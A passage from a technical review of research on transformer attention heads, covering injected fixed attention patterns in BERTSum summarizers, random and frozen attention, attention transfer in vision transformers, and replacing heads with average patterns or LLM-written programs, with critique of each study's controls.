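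The table shows the change in ROUGE-1 on CNN/DM relative to the plain model, which scored 40.50 without blocking and 41.07 with it. "Positional" means both the preceding-token and following-token patterns.

| Patterns injected | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Matching token | +0.03 | +0.67 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Positional | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Matching token and same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 |
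| Matching token and positional | +0.07 | +0.46 |
| Same sentence and positional | −0.01 | +0.27 |
| All | +0.92 | +0.86 |

Without blocking, neither the matching-token nor the same-sentence pattern helps much alone, but together they account for nearly the whole gain. Li and colleagues suggest that the combination lets the model rate a sentence by how often its words recur in the article. They compare this to TF-IDF, which rates a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in others.

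The results with blocking make that explanation less convincing. If the two patterns needed each other, their combined effect should exceed the sum of their separate effects. Without blocking it does, by 0.84 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.76 points, but with blocking the difference is 0.84 − 0.67 − 0.20 = −0.03, so the separate effects roughly add up. Blocking changes which sentences go into the summary but not the model's scores. The matching-token pattern may therefore improve the scores by itself, but also favour several sentences that repeat each other's words. Blocking would remove that repetition, and the same-sentence pattern might too.

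The matching-token mask could also help because of how BERTSum marks sentences. The model inserts the same marker token before each sentence, and the final classifier judges a sentence from the hidden state at its marker. As printed, the rule would make each marker attend only to itself and the other markers, so a matching-token head would pass information directly between sentences. A same-sentence head would collect each sentence's content at its marker. Together, the two heads could help a summarizer compare sentences even if repeated ordinary words contributed nothing. Exempting the markers from the mask would test this possibility.

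The positional patterns slightly worsened the summaries when injected alone, and they added at most 0.08 points when combined with the other two patterns. Li and colleagues think the positional patterns may need to be combined with patterns that cover more of the text. Their placement may also be a reason, since the heads that attended to neighbouring tokens in BERT were mostly in the lower layers, but the injected models had two such heads in every layer.

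### Extra heads for a pretrained BERT

In the second set of experiments, Li and colleagues added new heads to BERTSum itself and imposed the patterns on those. They left the existing heads unconstrained, including the ones in which they had found the patterns, because choosing which of BERT's own heads to constrain would have required a long search and risked overfitting.

For this they used projected attention layers, a design by Stickland and Murray (2019), in *BERT and PALs*. The original purpose was to let one BERT perform several tasks, with a small added component for each task. On a standard set of language tasks, this gave results comparable to those of separately fine-tuned models with about a seventh of the parameters. Each projected attention layer runs alongside one of BERT's ordinary layers:

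new hidden state = LN(h + B(h) + P(h)), where P(h) = D · attention(E · h)

h is the old hidden state, B(h) is the output of BERT's own layer, and LN rescales the result. The matrix E shrinks the hidden state from 768 entries to fewer, the new heads perform attention on the smaller vectors, and D expands the result back to 768. If P(h) is zero, the formula gives the original BERT, so a model can learn to ignore the added heads if they don't help.

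Li and colleagues shrank the hidden states to 256 entries and added four heads to each of BERT's 12 layers, one per pattern. They also trained a version with the same extra heads but no patterns, to separate the effect of the patterns from that of the added parameters. The table gives ROUGE-1 with and without trigram blocking.

| Model | CNN/DM | CNN/DM, blocking | NYT-50 | NYT-50, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
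| BERTSum | 42.33 | 42.97 | 48.37 | 47.58 |
| With extra heads | 42.34 | 42.96 | 48.56 | 47.78 |
| With extra heads and patterns | 42.58 | 43.07 | 48.74 | 48.25 |

Extra heads without patterns made no real difference on CNN/DM, while adding the patterns raised the score from 42.34 to 42.58. This is good evidence that the patterns themselves helped. Without blocking, the differences were statistically significant at the 99% level in a test that repeatedly resamples the test articles. But the 0.24 gain is only about a quarter of the gain in the six-layer models, and it drops to 0.11 with blocking.

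Li and colleagues describe the gain on NYT-50 as similar to the one on CNN/DM or slightly better. That is true of the 0.37-point gain over the original BERTSum, but extra heads without patterns account for 0.19 of those points, leaving 0.18 for the patterns. With blocking, the patterns add 0.47 points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how the summary is assembled.

None of these models was state of the art. Liu and Lapata had reported 43.25 on CNN/DM for their best BERTSum of the same size, with blocking, compared with 43.07 for the version with patterns. Li and colleagues say they did not tune their models extensively, because they wanted to compare versions trained under the same conditions.

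The patterns probably helped BERTSum less because its pretrained heads already attended in much the same way. The patterns came from BERTSum's own heads, whereas a six-layer model trained from scratch had to learn any such behaviour from the summarization data alone. BERTSum may also have gained less because it was the stronger model and had less room to improve.

### Whether the models used the injected heads

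A model can learn value vectors that make an injected head contribute almost nothing. To check for this, Li and colleagues recalculated head importance after training. They estimated importance from gradients, but their estimates agreed fairly well with the effect of removing heads from BERTSum. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.83, where 1 means they are proportional, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for two other estimates.

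In the enlarged BERTSum, heads with patterns had importance scores about a hundred times higher than the same extra heads without patterns. The version without patterns relied almost entirely on BERT's original layers, which explains why its summarization score barely changed on CNN/DM. In a six-layer summarizer with patterns in 4 of its 12 heads, the injected heads were more important than the others in almost every layer. The most important was the same-sentence head in the last layer, whose output feeds directly into the sentence representations the classifier uses.

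These scores are good evidence that the trained models depend on the injected heads, and Li and colleagues also cite them to support their claim that injection makes models more interpretable. But a high score doesn't show that a head matters because of the particular rule it follows. The head might matter because its constraint makes its output different from that of the unconstrained heads, which tend to duplicate one another. To separate these explanations, someone would have to measure the importance of heads with equally restrictive but arbitrary patterns.

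### Other datasets and other small models

Li and colleagues found the patterns using CNN/DM and WikiSection, then injected them into models for NYT-50 and Wiki-727K without repeating the search. Performance improved on both new datasets, except in one case on Wiki-727K. The eight-head model with four injected heads gained 1.25 ROUGE-1 points on NYT-50, more than it gained on CNN/DM.

This makes it unlikely that the patterns are artifacts of the datasets in which they were found. However, it is a fairly easy test of generality, because CNN/DM and NYT-50 are both collections of English news and the two segmentation datasets both come from Wikipedia. The models were also trained on the new datasets and learned new value vectors each time, so only a simple rule about where to attend was transferred. Li and colleagues left for future work the question of whether important patterns from one task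 help with another.

The 2021 version of the work also presented injection as a kind of knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Ordinary distillation trains the small model to imitate the large model's outputs or hidden states. Here a person passes on only a few rules about attention. Li and colleagues compared their 12-head model with two well-known distilled versions of BERT, using trigram blocking:

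| Six-layer model | CNN/DM | NYT-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with BERT embeddings | 41.38 | 45.35 |
| DistilBERT | 40.84 | 44.77 |
| TinyBERT | 42.16 | 46.97 |
| With BERT embeddings and patterns | 42.24 | 46.27 |

The model with patterns slightly outperformed TinyBERT on CNN/DM but did worse on NYT-50. That is impressive, since TinyBERT learned from far more of the large model's internal values. DistilBERT is a less demanding comparison, because even the model without patterns beat it on both datasets.

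### The efficiency claim

Li and colleagues argue that their models are also more efficient, because a head with a pattern needs fewer attention weights. They measure this by sparsity:

ρ = 1 − (permitted pairs) / N²

Sparsity is the share of token pairs that are masked out. In the "Cats sleep. Cats hunt." example, the matching-token mask permits 12 of 16 pairs, a sparsity of 0.25, and the same-sentence mask permits 8, a sparsity of 0.5. Across the four real datasets, sparsity averaged 0.86 for models with patterns in every head, so they used 14% of the pairs, or about 37,000 of the 262,144 pairs in a 512-token text. With patterns in 4 of 8 heads, the sparsity was 0.43.

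The computation needed for attention would fall in the same proportion if software skipped every forbidden pair. But the masking formula computes all the scores in QKᵀ before it discards the forbidden ones, so a direct implementation saves no computation. The fixed heads do save computation, because they don't need queries, keys or scores. Li and colleagues give the theoretical complexity but report no measurements of running time or memory. Attention is also only part of a transformer's total computation, and the patterns don't change how long the feed-forward networks take.

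It is still interesting that such sparse models performed well. Li and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work in which very sparse fixed patterns often made transformers worse. But their evidence comes mostly from small models with weak baselines, and the strongest plain model on Wiki-727K got worse when every head had a pattern.

### Which comparisons are missing

The experiments include useful controls. Every model with patterns is compared with a plain model of the same size, and the enlarged BERTSum is also compared with a version whose extra heads are unconstrained. Tests of different combinations show that some patterns contribute much more than others. Results vary little between seeds, so luck in training is not the main explanation for the results.

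None of these comparisons shows whether the benefit comes from the content of a pattern or simply from constraining a head. Testing this would require a random mask that permits as many positions for each word as the matching-token mask does, but chooses them at random. If a model with random masks also gained 0.9 ROUGE points, the benefit would come from restricting attention, perhaps because a small model has less to learn or because its heads become more varied. If it gained nothing, the benefit would come from the particular relations between words.

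Li and colleagues also didn't test patterns from heads that seemed unimportant, such as attention to punctuation or separators. They discarded these before injection, so they could not check whether the patterns selected by the importance ranking were more useful than those it rejected. Nor did they compare their patterns with ones an expert might have proposed without inspecting BERT. Researchers had already used attention to neighbouring words and attention within sentences in other models, so searching BERT for patterns may have contributed less than the results suggest.

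The positional patterns are a limited substitute for a random mask. Injected alone, they constrained two heads in every layer and made the summaries slightly worse, so constraining heads doesn't always help. But each of these heads could attend to only one position, while a matching-token head could still choose among several, and often among all of them. A random mask that left the same amount of choice might have quite a different effect.

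## Would other attention patterns have helped as much?

Li, Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether arbitrary patterns would have worked as well as theirs. Other researchers have imposed positional, random and average patterns on transformers during training, mostly to find out how much of attention a model needs to learn. That depends on the task, how many heads they constrain and how much training follows.

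### Fixed positions in translation

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with patterns based only on position. Three heads put all their weight on one token each, either the current, the previous or the next. The other four spread it over the words further left, the words further right, or the whole sentence with an emphasis on its start or end. For example, when the sixth word attends to the words further left, the first four words get weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64.

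With 2.9 million training sentences, fixing seven of the eight heads lowered the English-to-German BLEU score from 25.02 to 24.63, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model with one learned head per layer and no fixed heads scored 23.87, so the fixed heads contributed something. Fixing the eighth head as well gave 24.64.

With little training data, the fixed patterns were better than learned ones. On 133,000 Vietnamese-to-English sentences, they raised BLEU from 26.15 to 29.16. Raganato and colleagues had expected this, because a model may struggle to learn even simple positional patterns from so few examples. The same could be true of the small summarizers that Li, Xiao and colleagues trained from scratch.

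Translation involves two kinds of attention. In self-attention, positions attend to others in the same sentence. In cross-attention, the decoder attends to the source sentence. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, fixed all the self-attention in both halves of the model. Each head's weights followed a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token. A head centred on the current token gave it 0.40, its neighbours 0.24 each and the next tokens out 0.054 each. These are the results for English to Romanian:

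| Version of the model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All attention learned | 33.0 |
| Self-attention fixed | 32.9 |
| Self-attention removed | 27.0 |
| Self-attention and cross-attention fixed | 25.5 |
| Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head | 30.4 |

Moving information between neighbouring words raised the score by about six BLEU points, and learning where to move it from added another 0.1. Replacing learned self-attention with fixed patterns lowered the score more on some datasets, by up to 1.2 points for English to French. In cross-attention, however, a rule based on position cannot reliably find the source word that the decoder needs next, because languages order their words differently.

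### Random tables, syntax and discourse

Attending to nearby words is a sensible fixed pattern. In *Synthesizer*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) tried a much less sensible one, replacing a head's scores with a table of initially random numbers that was the same for every text. In one version the table never changed, and in another it was learned along with the rest of the model.

| Attention | English–German BLEU | Language-model perplexity |
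|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.67 | 38.21 |
| One learned table per head | 27.27 | 40.60 |
| One random table per head, never changed | 23.89 | 50.52 |

The learned table did nearly as well as ordinary attention in translation, although its weights did not depend on the words in the sentence. The fixed random table lowered the score by almost four BLEU points, far more than the positional patterns did. The experiments differ in other ways, but this suggests that the choice of pattern matters a good deal when it applies to every head.

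Tay and colleagues also tested models that summarize CNN/Daily Mail articles. Replacing ordinary attention with the learned table lowered ROUGE-L from 35.77 to 33.10, and they concluded that summarization probably needs scores computed from pairs of tokens. In dialogue, however, the learned table beat ordinary attention on most measures.

Linguistic structure is another source of patterns. *Do We Really Need That Many Parameters In Transformer For Extractive Summarization?* (2020) used discourse trees, which represent how the parts of a document relate to one another. *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (2018) used syntax to help a model work out who did what to whom, and it outperformed the best earlier systems on two benchmarks. This result shows that the whole design works well, but showing that the syntax was responsible would also require testing the same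 design with wrong or arbitrary trees.

### Random matrices and random weights

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of random attention in decoders based on the Llama design. In the first, Frozen-QK, each head's query and key matrices keep their random starting values throughout training. The attention weights still depend on the text because the head computes them from hidden states, so the rest of the model can learn to put information into the hidden states where the random matrices will pick it up.

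In the second model, MixiT, the mixing table itself is random and never changes. Each position keeps its own content and adds a random mixture of content from other positions. The table's entries can be negative, so they are not attention weights in the strict sense. Training still changes the value vectors and feed-forward networks.

| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
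| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Retrieving a value from a list of pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of such lookups | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |

MixiT matched the ordinary model on the first three tasks but failed at retrieval. In that task, a model might read "c 4 a 9 b 2" followed by "a", and have to answer "9". Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. This takes two steps. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the hidden state at "9" contains the information that "a" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, then matches the final "a" with that information. The right position varies from text to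 text, so no single table can point to it every time.

Dong and colleagues found this two-step arrangement in Frozen-QK. The attention plot looks like that of a head that learned to match tokens, but the head's query and key matrices were frozen, and the rest of the model adapted to them. Studying one component alone can therefore be misleading. Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer with frozen query and key matrices can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs, for inputs within a bounded range. The proof does not extend to MixiT, whose mixing step is linear.

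Language modelling fell between these extremes. On Wikipedia text, the logarithm of perplexity was 2.78 for the ordinary model, 3.07 for Frozen-QK and 3.73 for MixiT. Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as surprisingly close to the ordinary model, but the gaps look larger in the perplexities themselves, which are about 16, 22 and 42 if the logarithms are natural. On a set of educational web pages, Frozen-QK was only about 12% worse than the ordinary model, while MixiT's perplexity was nearly three times as high.

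Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task requires a model to reason about its context. The test works for that purpose, but it is much weaker evidence of how an ordinary model performs the task, because a transformer may use content-dependent attention to classify reviews even though another model can manage without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights had the same limitation.

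### Freezing heads at their average pattern

All-or-nothing experiments don't show whether some heads need content-dependent attention more than others. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model normally for half its training, then froze the attention weights of selected heads and finished training. They designed this method, Selective Attention Freezing, to reduce the compute used in training. Each frozen head applies the same attention weights to every text, but its value and output matrices keep learning.

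Their main model had 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and read texts of 4,096 tokens. To choose heads, they ran 32 texts through the half-trained model and measured how much each head's weights varied:

variance = (1 / ((N − 1)T²)) Σₙ Σᵢⱼ (αᵢⱼ in text n − average αᵢⱼ)²

N is the number of texts and T is their length. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, with weights of (0.8, 0.2) in one text and (0.6, 0.4) in another. The averages are (0.7, 0.3), so each weight differs from its average by 0.1. The four squared differences add up to 0.04, and dividing by the two positions gives a variance of 0.02. A second head with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have a variance of 0.5, so the first head is the better candidate for freezing.

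The researchers then compared five ways to fill in the frozen weights. The table shows how much each one raised final perplexity relative to a model with no frozen heads.

| Pattern | How the weights are set | 25% of heads frozen | 50% of heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights | Average the attention weights over the texts | 0.662% | 2.649% |
| Average scores | Average the scores, then apply the softmax | 0.665% | 2.780% |
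| Dirichlet sample | Draw each row of weights at random around its average | 0.687% | 2.825% |
| Structured random | Draw a random preference for each position and each distance | 0.773% | 3.214% |
| Gaussian sample | Draw each score at random around its average, then apply the softmax | 0.775% | 3.254% |

The random patterns are drawn once and kept fixed. In the structured random pattern, the weight from position i to position j is proportional to exp(aⱼ + rᵢ₋ⱼ), where a and r are lists of random numbers. This pattern uses nothing the head had learned, yet with 25% of heads frozen it raised perplexity by only 0.11 percentage points more than the head's own average weights did. Perplexity was about 24.14 with the structured random pattern and 24.12 with the average weights, compared with 23.96 for the ordinary model. These figures come from one training run per pattern, but average weights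 also beat structured random ones at every replacement time and rate the researchers tested.

The difference may be small partly because the selected heads already attended very broadly. They put 19% of their weight on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. They were not attention sinks, since the first token received only 0.023% of their weight on average. Weights spread over thousands of positions cannot vary much in absolute terms, so the variance criterion tends to select such heads. The structured random pattern is also broad, and in a text of 4,096 tokens its largest weight would typically be only a few per cent. Replacing one broad pattern with another is a mild change, and a random pattern concentrated on a few positions might do more damage.

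The choice of heads mattered more than the choice of pattern. In a separate comparison over three training runs, freezing the low-variance heads at their averages raised perplexity by 0.66%, while freezing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer raised it by about 1.28%. The increase stayed small in a larger model with a billion parameters, where freezing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.51% in a single run.

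### How far later training repairs the damage

Most of the damage from freezing heads disappears with further training. With 25% of heads frozen at their average weights, the final cost depended on when the freezing took place:

| Share of training completed before freezing | Increase in final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.724% |
| 50% | 0.662% |
| 75% | 0.936% |
| 100% | 8.168% |

Freezing heads after training raises perplexity about 12 times as much as freezing them halfway through. Part of that difference could arise because a fully trained model relies more on its heads. But later training also evidently removed most of the damage from freezing them at the midpoint. Perplexity rose by 5.09% immediately after that freeze, and the gap had shrunk to 0.67% by the end of training, although the two measurements used different samples of text.

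The rest of the model does nearly all of this adapting. When Li, Tai and colleagues let training adjust the frozen patterns too, perplexity improved by only another 0.01%. The initial rise in perplexity also predicted the final result poorly. Another selection method chose heads whose replacement raised perplexity by only 4.14% at first, but that model finished 0.79% worse than the ordinary one.

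A model that performs well after retraining with an imposed attention pattern has learned to work with that pattern, but the original model may still have depended heavily on its own attention weights. The 8.2% increase is better evidence about such dependence, because the model had no time to adapt.

Li, Tai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a much larger open model, without retraining it. They replaced some heads' attention patterns with each head's average pattern and measured accuracy on five standard tasks. Replacing 10% of the heads lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points, 20% by 1.79 and 30% by 4.79. Some heads in this model apparently need little more than a fixed pattern for these tasks. However, the tasks only require the model to rank a few possible answers, so it can still rank the right one first even when its probabilities have changed. The result also depended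 strongly on which heads they chose. When they selected heads using KL divergence to measure variation instead, replacing 10% lowered accuracy by 3.27 points.

### Freezing compared with removing

If a random pattern is little worse than an average one, the frozen heads may not be contributing much. To test this, Li, Tai and colleagues removed the same heads at the midpoint and trained on the same number of tokens. Removing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.81%, compared with 0.66% for freezing them. With half the heads, the figures were 3.03% and 2.50%. Moving information with a fixed pattern was better than moving none, but removing 25% of the heads still did little harm.

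A head whose attention weights hardly change from text to text can still matter to the model. In another experiment, the researchers intervened later and also tested removing the heads with the lowest gradient-based importance scores, similar to those of Michel and colleagues. This raised perplexity by 1.3%. Freezing the low-variance heads raised it by 1.6%, and removing those low-variance heads raised it by 2.0%.

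The most surprising result came from a retrieval task much like the one MixiT failed. Li, Tai and colleagues took the models from the later intervention, in which training time was equal, and trained them further to look up values in lists of eight pairs. All of them scored above 99.5%. The researchers then tested them on lists of 64 pairs:

| Model | Accuracy with 64 pairs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 26.2% |
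| 25% of heads frozen at their averages | 54.4% |
| Same heads removed | 29.0% |
| Least important heads removed | 26.6% |

This doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues, because three-quarters of the heads in the frozen model could still respond to the text and perform the lookup. Li, Tai and colleagues take the result as a sign that the frozen heads remain useful for retrieval. But the frozen model did better than the ordinary one, so freezing must have changed what the model learned, perhaps by leaving the lookup to fewer heads. We therefore can't infer much from the score about how the ordinary model retrieves values.

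The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The 54.4% is an average over three training runs, with a standard error of 8.7 points. When the researchers froze heads at the midpoint instead, the frozen model scored 28.3% and the ordinary one 23.5%. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task gave no consistent benefit, and on longer texts with only eight pairs the frozen model did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

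### Copying a teacher's attention

Average patterns discard whatever depends on the input. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) kept that part and discarded nearly everything else. They used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Their teacher model had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They gave its attention weights to a student whose other parameters started from random values, and trained the student to classify images.

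In the copying version, the teacher processes each image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention weights for that image. In the distillation version, the student computes its own attention weights and is penalized when they differ from the teacher's, so it can run without the teacher after training.

| How the model was trained | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with its own attention | 83.0% |
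| Copying the trained teacher's attention | 85.1% |
| Imitating the trained teacher's attention | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning the teacher itself | 85.7% |
| Copying the attention of an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Imitating the attention of an untrained teacher | 76.3% |

Copying the trained teacher's attention patterns closed 78% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning, and imitating them closed all of it. The untrained teacher provided a control that the BERTSum experiments lacked. Its attention depended on the image but did not reflect any training, and imposing it made the student perform much worse than one with no teacher. The benefit therefore came from what the trained teacher's patterns contained, not merely from fixing the student's attention in advance.

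This control did far more damage than the structured random patterns did in the language model, probably for several reasons. It applied to every head, whereas Li, Tai and colleagues froze a quarter of the heads. They also chose heads that varied little and trained the model normally first.

Li, Tian and colleagues found that the students' hidden states differed from the fine-tuned teacher's about as much as those of an independently trained model did. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two models made somewhat different mistakes. Two models can evidently share attention patterns while extracting different information from the image, so an attention heatmap that fits both cannot fully explain the behaviour of either.

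Copying the teacher's attention helped less when the images changed. On one set of unusually difficult photographs, the fine-tuned teacher scored 56.5%, the distilled student 54.3% and the student that copied attention 48.9%. When the teacher had trained on a different image collection, the student that copied its attention scored 83.1%, hardly better than a student trained from scratch.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 model families. Seven families helped the student, but four made it perform worse than a student trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Their version of copying differs from the original because, as they describe it, the student applies the teacher's frozen attention matrices to its own hidden states, so its attention weights need not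 match the teacher's. But the same four families also failed when the student learned to imitate the teacher's attention weights directly.

The researchers traced the failures to differences in design. For example, some teachers had a component that rescales the output of each block, and the standard student did not. Adding the missing components to the student with random starting values turned the losses into gains for all four families. The components did not help by themselves. In one case, adding them to a student trained from scratch lowered its accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%.

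Qin and colleagues also measured how well each teacher's attention picked out the main object in an image. One teacher that failed scored 69.8%, while one that succeeded scored 51.6%, so attention maps that look more sensible to people were not reliably more useful to another model. A pattern's usefulness depended partly on the model that received it. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting cases where a pattern found in BERT fails to help a smaller transformer.

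### Which tasks need attention that depends on content

A model needs content-dependent attention when the relevant information can be anywhere and only the text shows where, as in retrieval and in cross-attention for translation. For adding numbers of a fixed length, checking parentheses and judging the sentiment of a review, a fixed mixture of the tokens can be enough, because later parts of the model can compute the answer from the combined information. Self-attention in translation needs little flexibility as long as information can pass between neighbouring words. Language modelling needs some heads that respond to content, but a substantial minority can follow fixed patterns with little loss in performance if the model is trained long enough to adapt.

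Summarization also seems to benefit from content-dependent attention. Replacing ordinary attention scores with Tay and colleagues' learned tables made summaries worse, and adding the tables to those scores improved ROUGE-L by only 0.18. This fits with Li, Xiao and colleagues' results, in which the matching-token pattern helped more than the positional ones. The choice of pattern therefore probably mattered in their experiments, although the two groups used different kinds of summarizer.

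## Can heads in a trained model be replaced by fixed patterns or written rules?

Replacement tests a trained model more directly than injection does, because the rest of the model cannot adapt. Researchers swap a head's attention weights for a chosen pattern, leave everything else unchanged and compare the outputs. The later layers were trained with the original head, so if the outputs barely change, the pattern was probably an adequate substitute on those texts. This is a much stricter test, as Li, Tai and colleagues found when they froze heads after training instead of partway through.

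A large change in the outputs is harder to interpret, because the pattern may lack information that the head used to supply, or it may give the later layers unfamiliar values that mislead them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the second effect "spoofing" and distinguishes it from the loss of information.

### Average patterns in frozen models

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested BERT and two later encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used that average for every text. They also put BERT's separator token in the same place in every input, which makes a fixed pattern more workable.

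They froze the transformers and trained only a new classifier for each task and each version of the model. The classifier combined the hidden states from every layer and passed the result through a small network. To choose which heads to replace first, they ran a preliminary round of training in which each head used a blend of its own weights and its average:

blended weights = λ × (own weights) + (1 − λ) × (average weights)

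The researchers trained a value λ for each head and replaced the heads with the lowest values first. They then discarded the λ values and trained only a new classifier, so the classifier could adapt to the fixed patterns but the transformer could not.

With every head replaced, scores on six tasks fell by an average of 8%. Replacing half the heads made little difference and sometimes improved the scores. For the smaller version of RoBERTa, Hassid and colleagues also replaced every head with cruder patterns:

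| Attention weights | Grammaticality | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Inference | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average of each head | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fading with distance | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Own position only | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| All zero (heads deleted) | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

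The bottom row shows that some of these tasks barely depend on attention. Deleting every head lowers the paraphrase score only from 0.85 to 0.80, so that task is a poor test of whether a pattern is good. Finding names is a better test, and there the averaged patterns recover most of the score lost through deletion. Across the six tasks, RoBERTa's scores fall by an average of 26% with deletion and 9% with the averaged patterns, so these learned patterns evidently contain useful information about where to attend. However, the score for judging grammaticality fell by a third even with the averaged patterns.

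Performance fell more on predicting hidden words, the task these models were originally trained for. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, so perplexity roughly tripled or quadrupled if the logarithms are natural. Hassid and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models are too specialised in this task to cope with changes, rather than because the task needs more attention. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting hidden words, so it also had less performance to lose.

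If a head's average pattern works as well as the weights it computes for each text, then the details specific to one text's heatmap for that head were not needed for the result. Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations drawn from attention weights may not be crucial to these models' success. They also found that models that performed better originally lost more when the averages were used, so the conclusion may not hold for much stronger models.

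### Programs that predict a head's attention

Unlike an average pattern, a program's output can depend on the words in a text. Hayes and colleagues used language models to write Python programs that reproduce the attention weights of heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. This automates the kind of inspection that Li, Xiao and colleagues did by eye. The programs can also produce graded patterns, which yes-or-no predicates cannot.

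For each head, Hayes and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o samples of the head's attention weights on several sentences, grouped from high to low. In one sentence, for example, a first-layer head in GPT-2 had a weight of 1.000 from "everywhere" to itself, 0.968 from the final full stop to itself, and 0.022 from that full stop to an earlier punctuation mark. Claude or GPT-4o then had to write a function that takes a raw sentence and returns a full table of weights. The function could use grammatical labels from standard software, but not the hidden states of the model being studied.

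The researchers then scored the programs on new sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They kept a library of fewer than 1,000 programs and matched each head with the program that fitted it best. Their score is the overlap between the real weights α and the predicted weights p, also known as intersection over union:

overlap = Σ min(α, p) / Σ max(α, p)

Suppose a head's real weights for one position are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller number in each pair is 0.7, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.7. The larger is 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. The overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54, although the program put 70% of the attention in the right place. Because each row of weights sums to 1, an overlap of 0.75 means that about 86% of the attention is in the right place.

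The best programs had a mean overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. Most of BERT's heads scored low. The means are a little uncertain because an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama and describes Llama-3B's matches as generally moderate.

A program can also get a high overlap score while completely missing a head's real function. If a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token, a program that always picks the first token scores 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82. Hayes and colleagues note that many positions in Llama-3B attend mostly to the first token but occasionally do something else. That occasional behaviour may be the head's real function, as with the head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes.

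### Running the models on programs

Hayes and colleagues next inserted the programs into the running models, with no further training. Each program supplied the attention weights, and the head kept its own value vectors. They started with the heads that the programs fitted best. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% across the three models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

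Perplexity generally rose less when the program replacing a head overlapped with it more closely. This makes the overlap score a more credible guide to how much a replacement will harm the model's performance. The question-answering results are less precise because each of the six benchmarks had only 200 questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a modest loss could go unnoticed.

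Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of all heads. Whether their results support this conclusion depends on how well the models perform with other replacements.

The researchers sorted their programs into categories, such as positional and linguistic. As a control, they replaced heads with random programs, each from a different category than the head's best match. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. With 25% replaced, Llama-3B got 48.3% of the questions right on a benchmark with two options and 25.7% on one with four, about the same as guessing.

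The choice of program therefore matters a great deal. None of the three models passed the researchers' own check that the categories were cleanly separate, so some "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones, which makes the size of the damage more striking. But spoofing could account for much of that damage. If a head normally attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing, a program that sends its attention to nouns will add unwanted content to every hidden state. The control shows that the matched programs avoid this kind of harm, but not that they reproduce anything useful.

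**Deleting the heads.** Setting a head's output to zero is a stricter comparison, because a program that captures something useful should do better than nothing. The results differ between models:

| Measure | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Programs better at every level | About equal up to a quarter of heads | Programs better at every level |
| Question answering | About equal up to half of heads | About equal up to a third of heads | |

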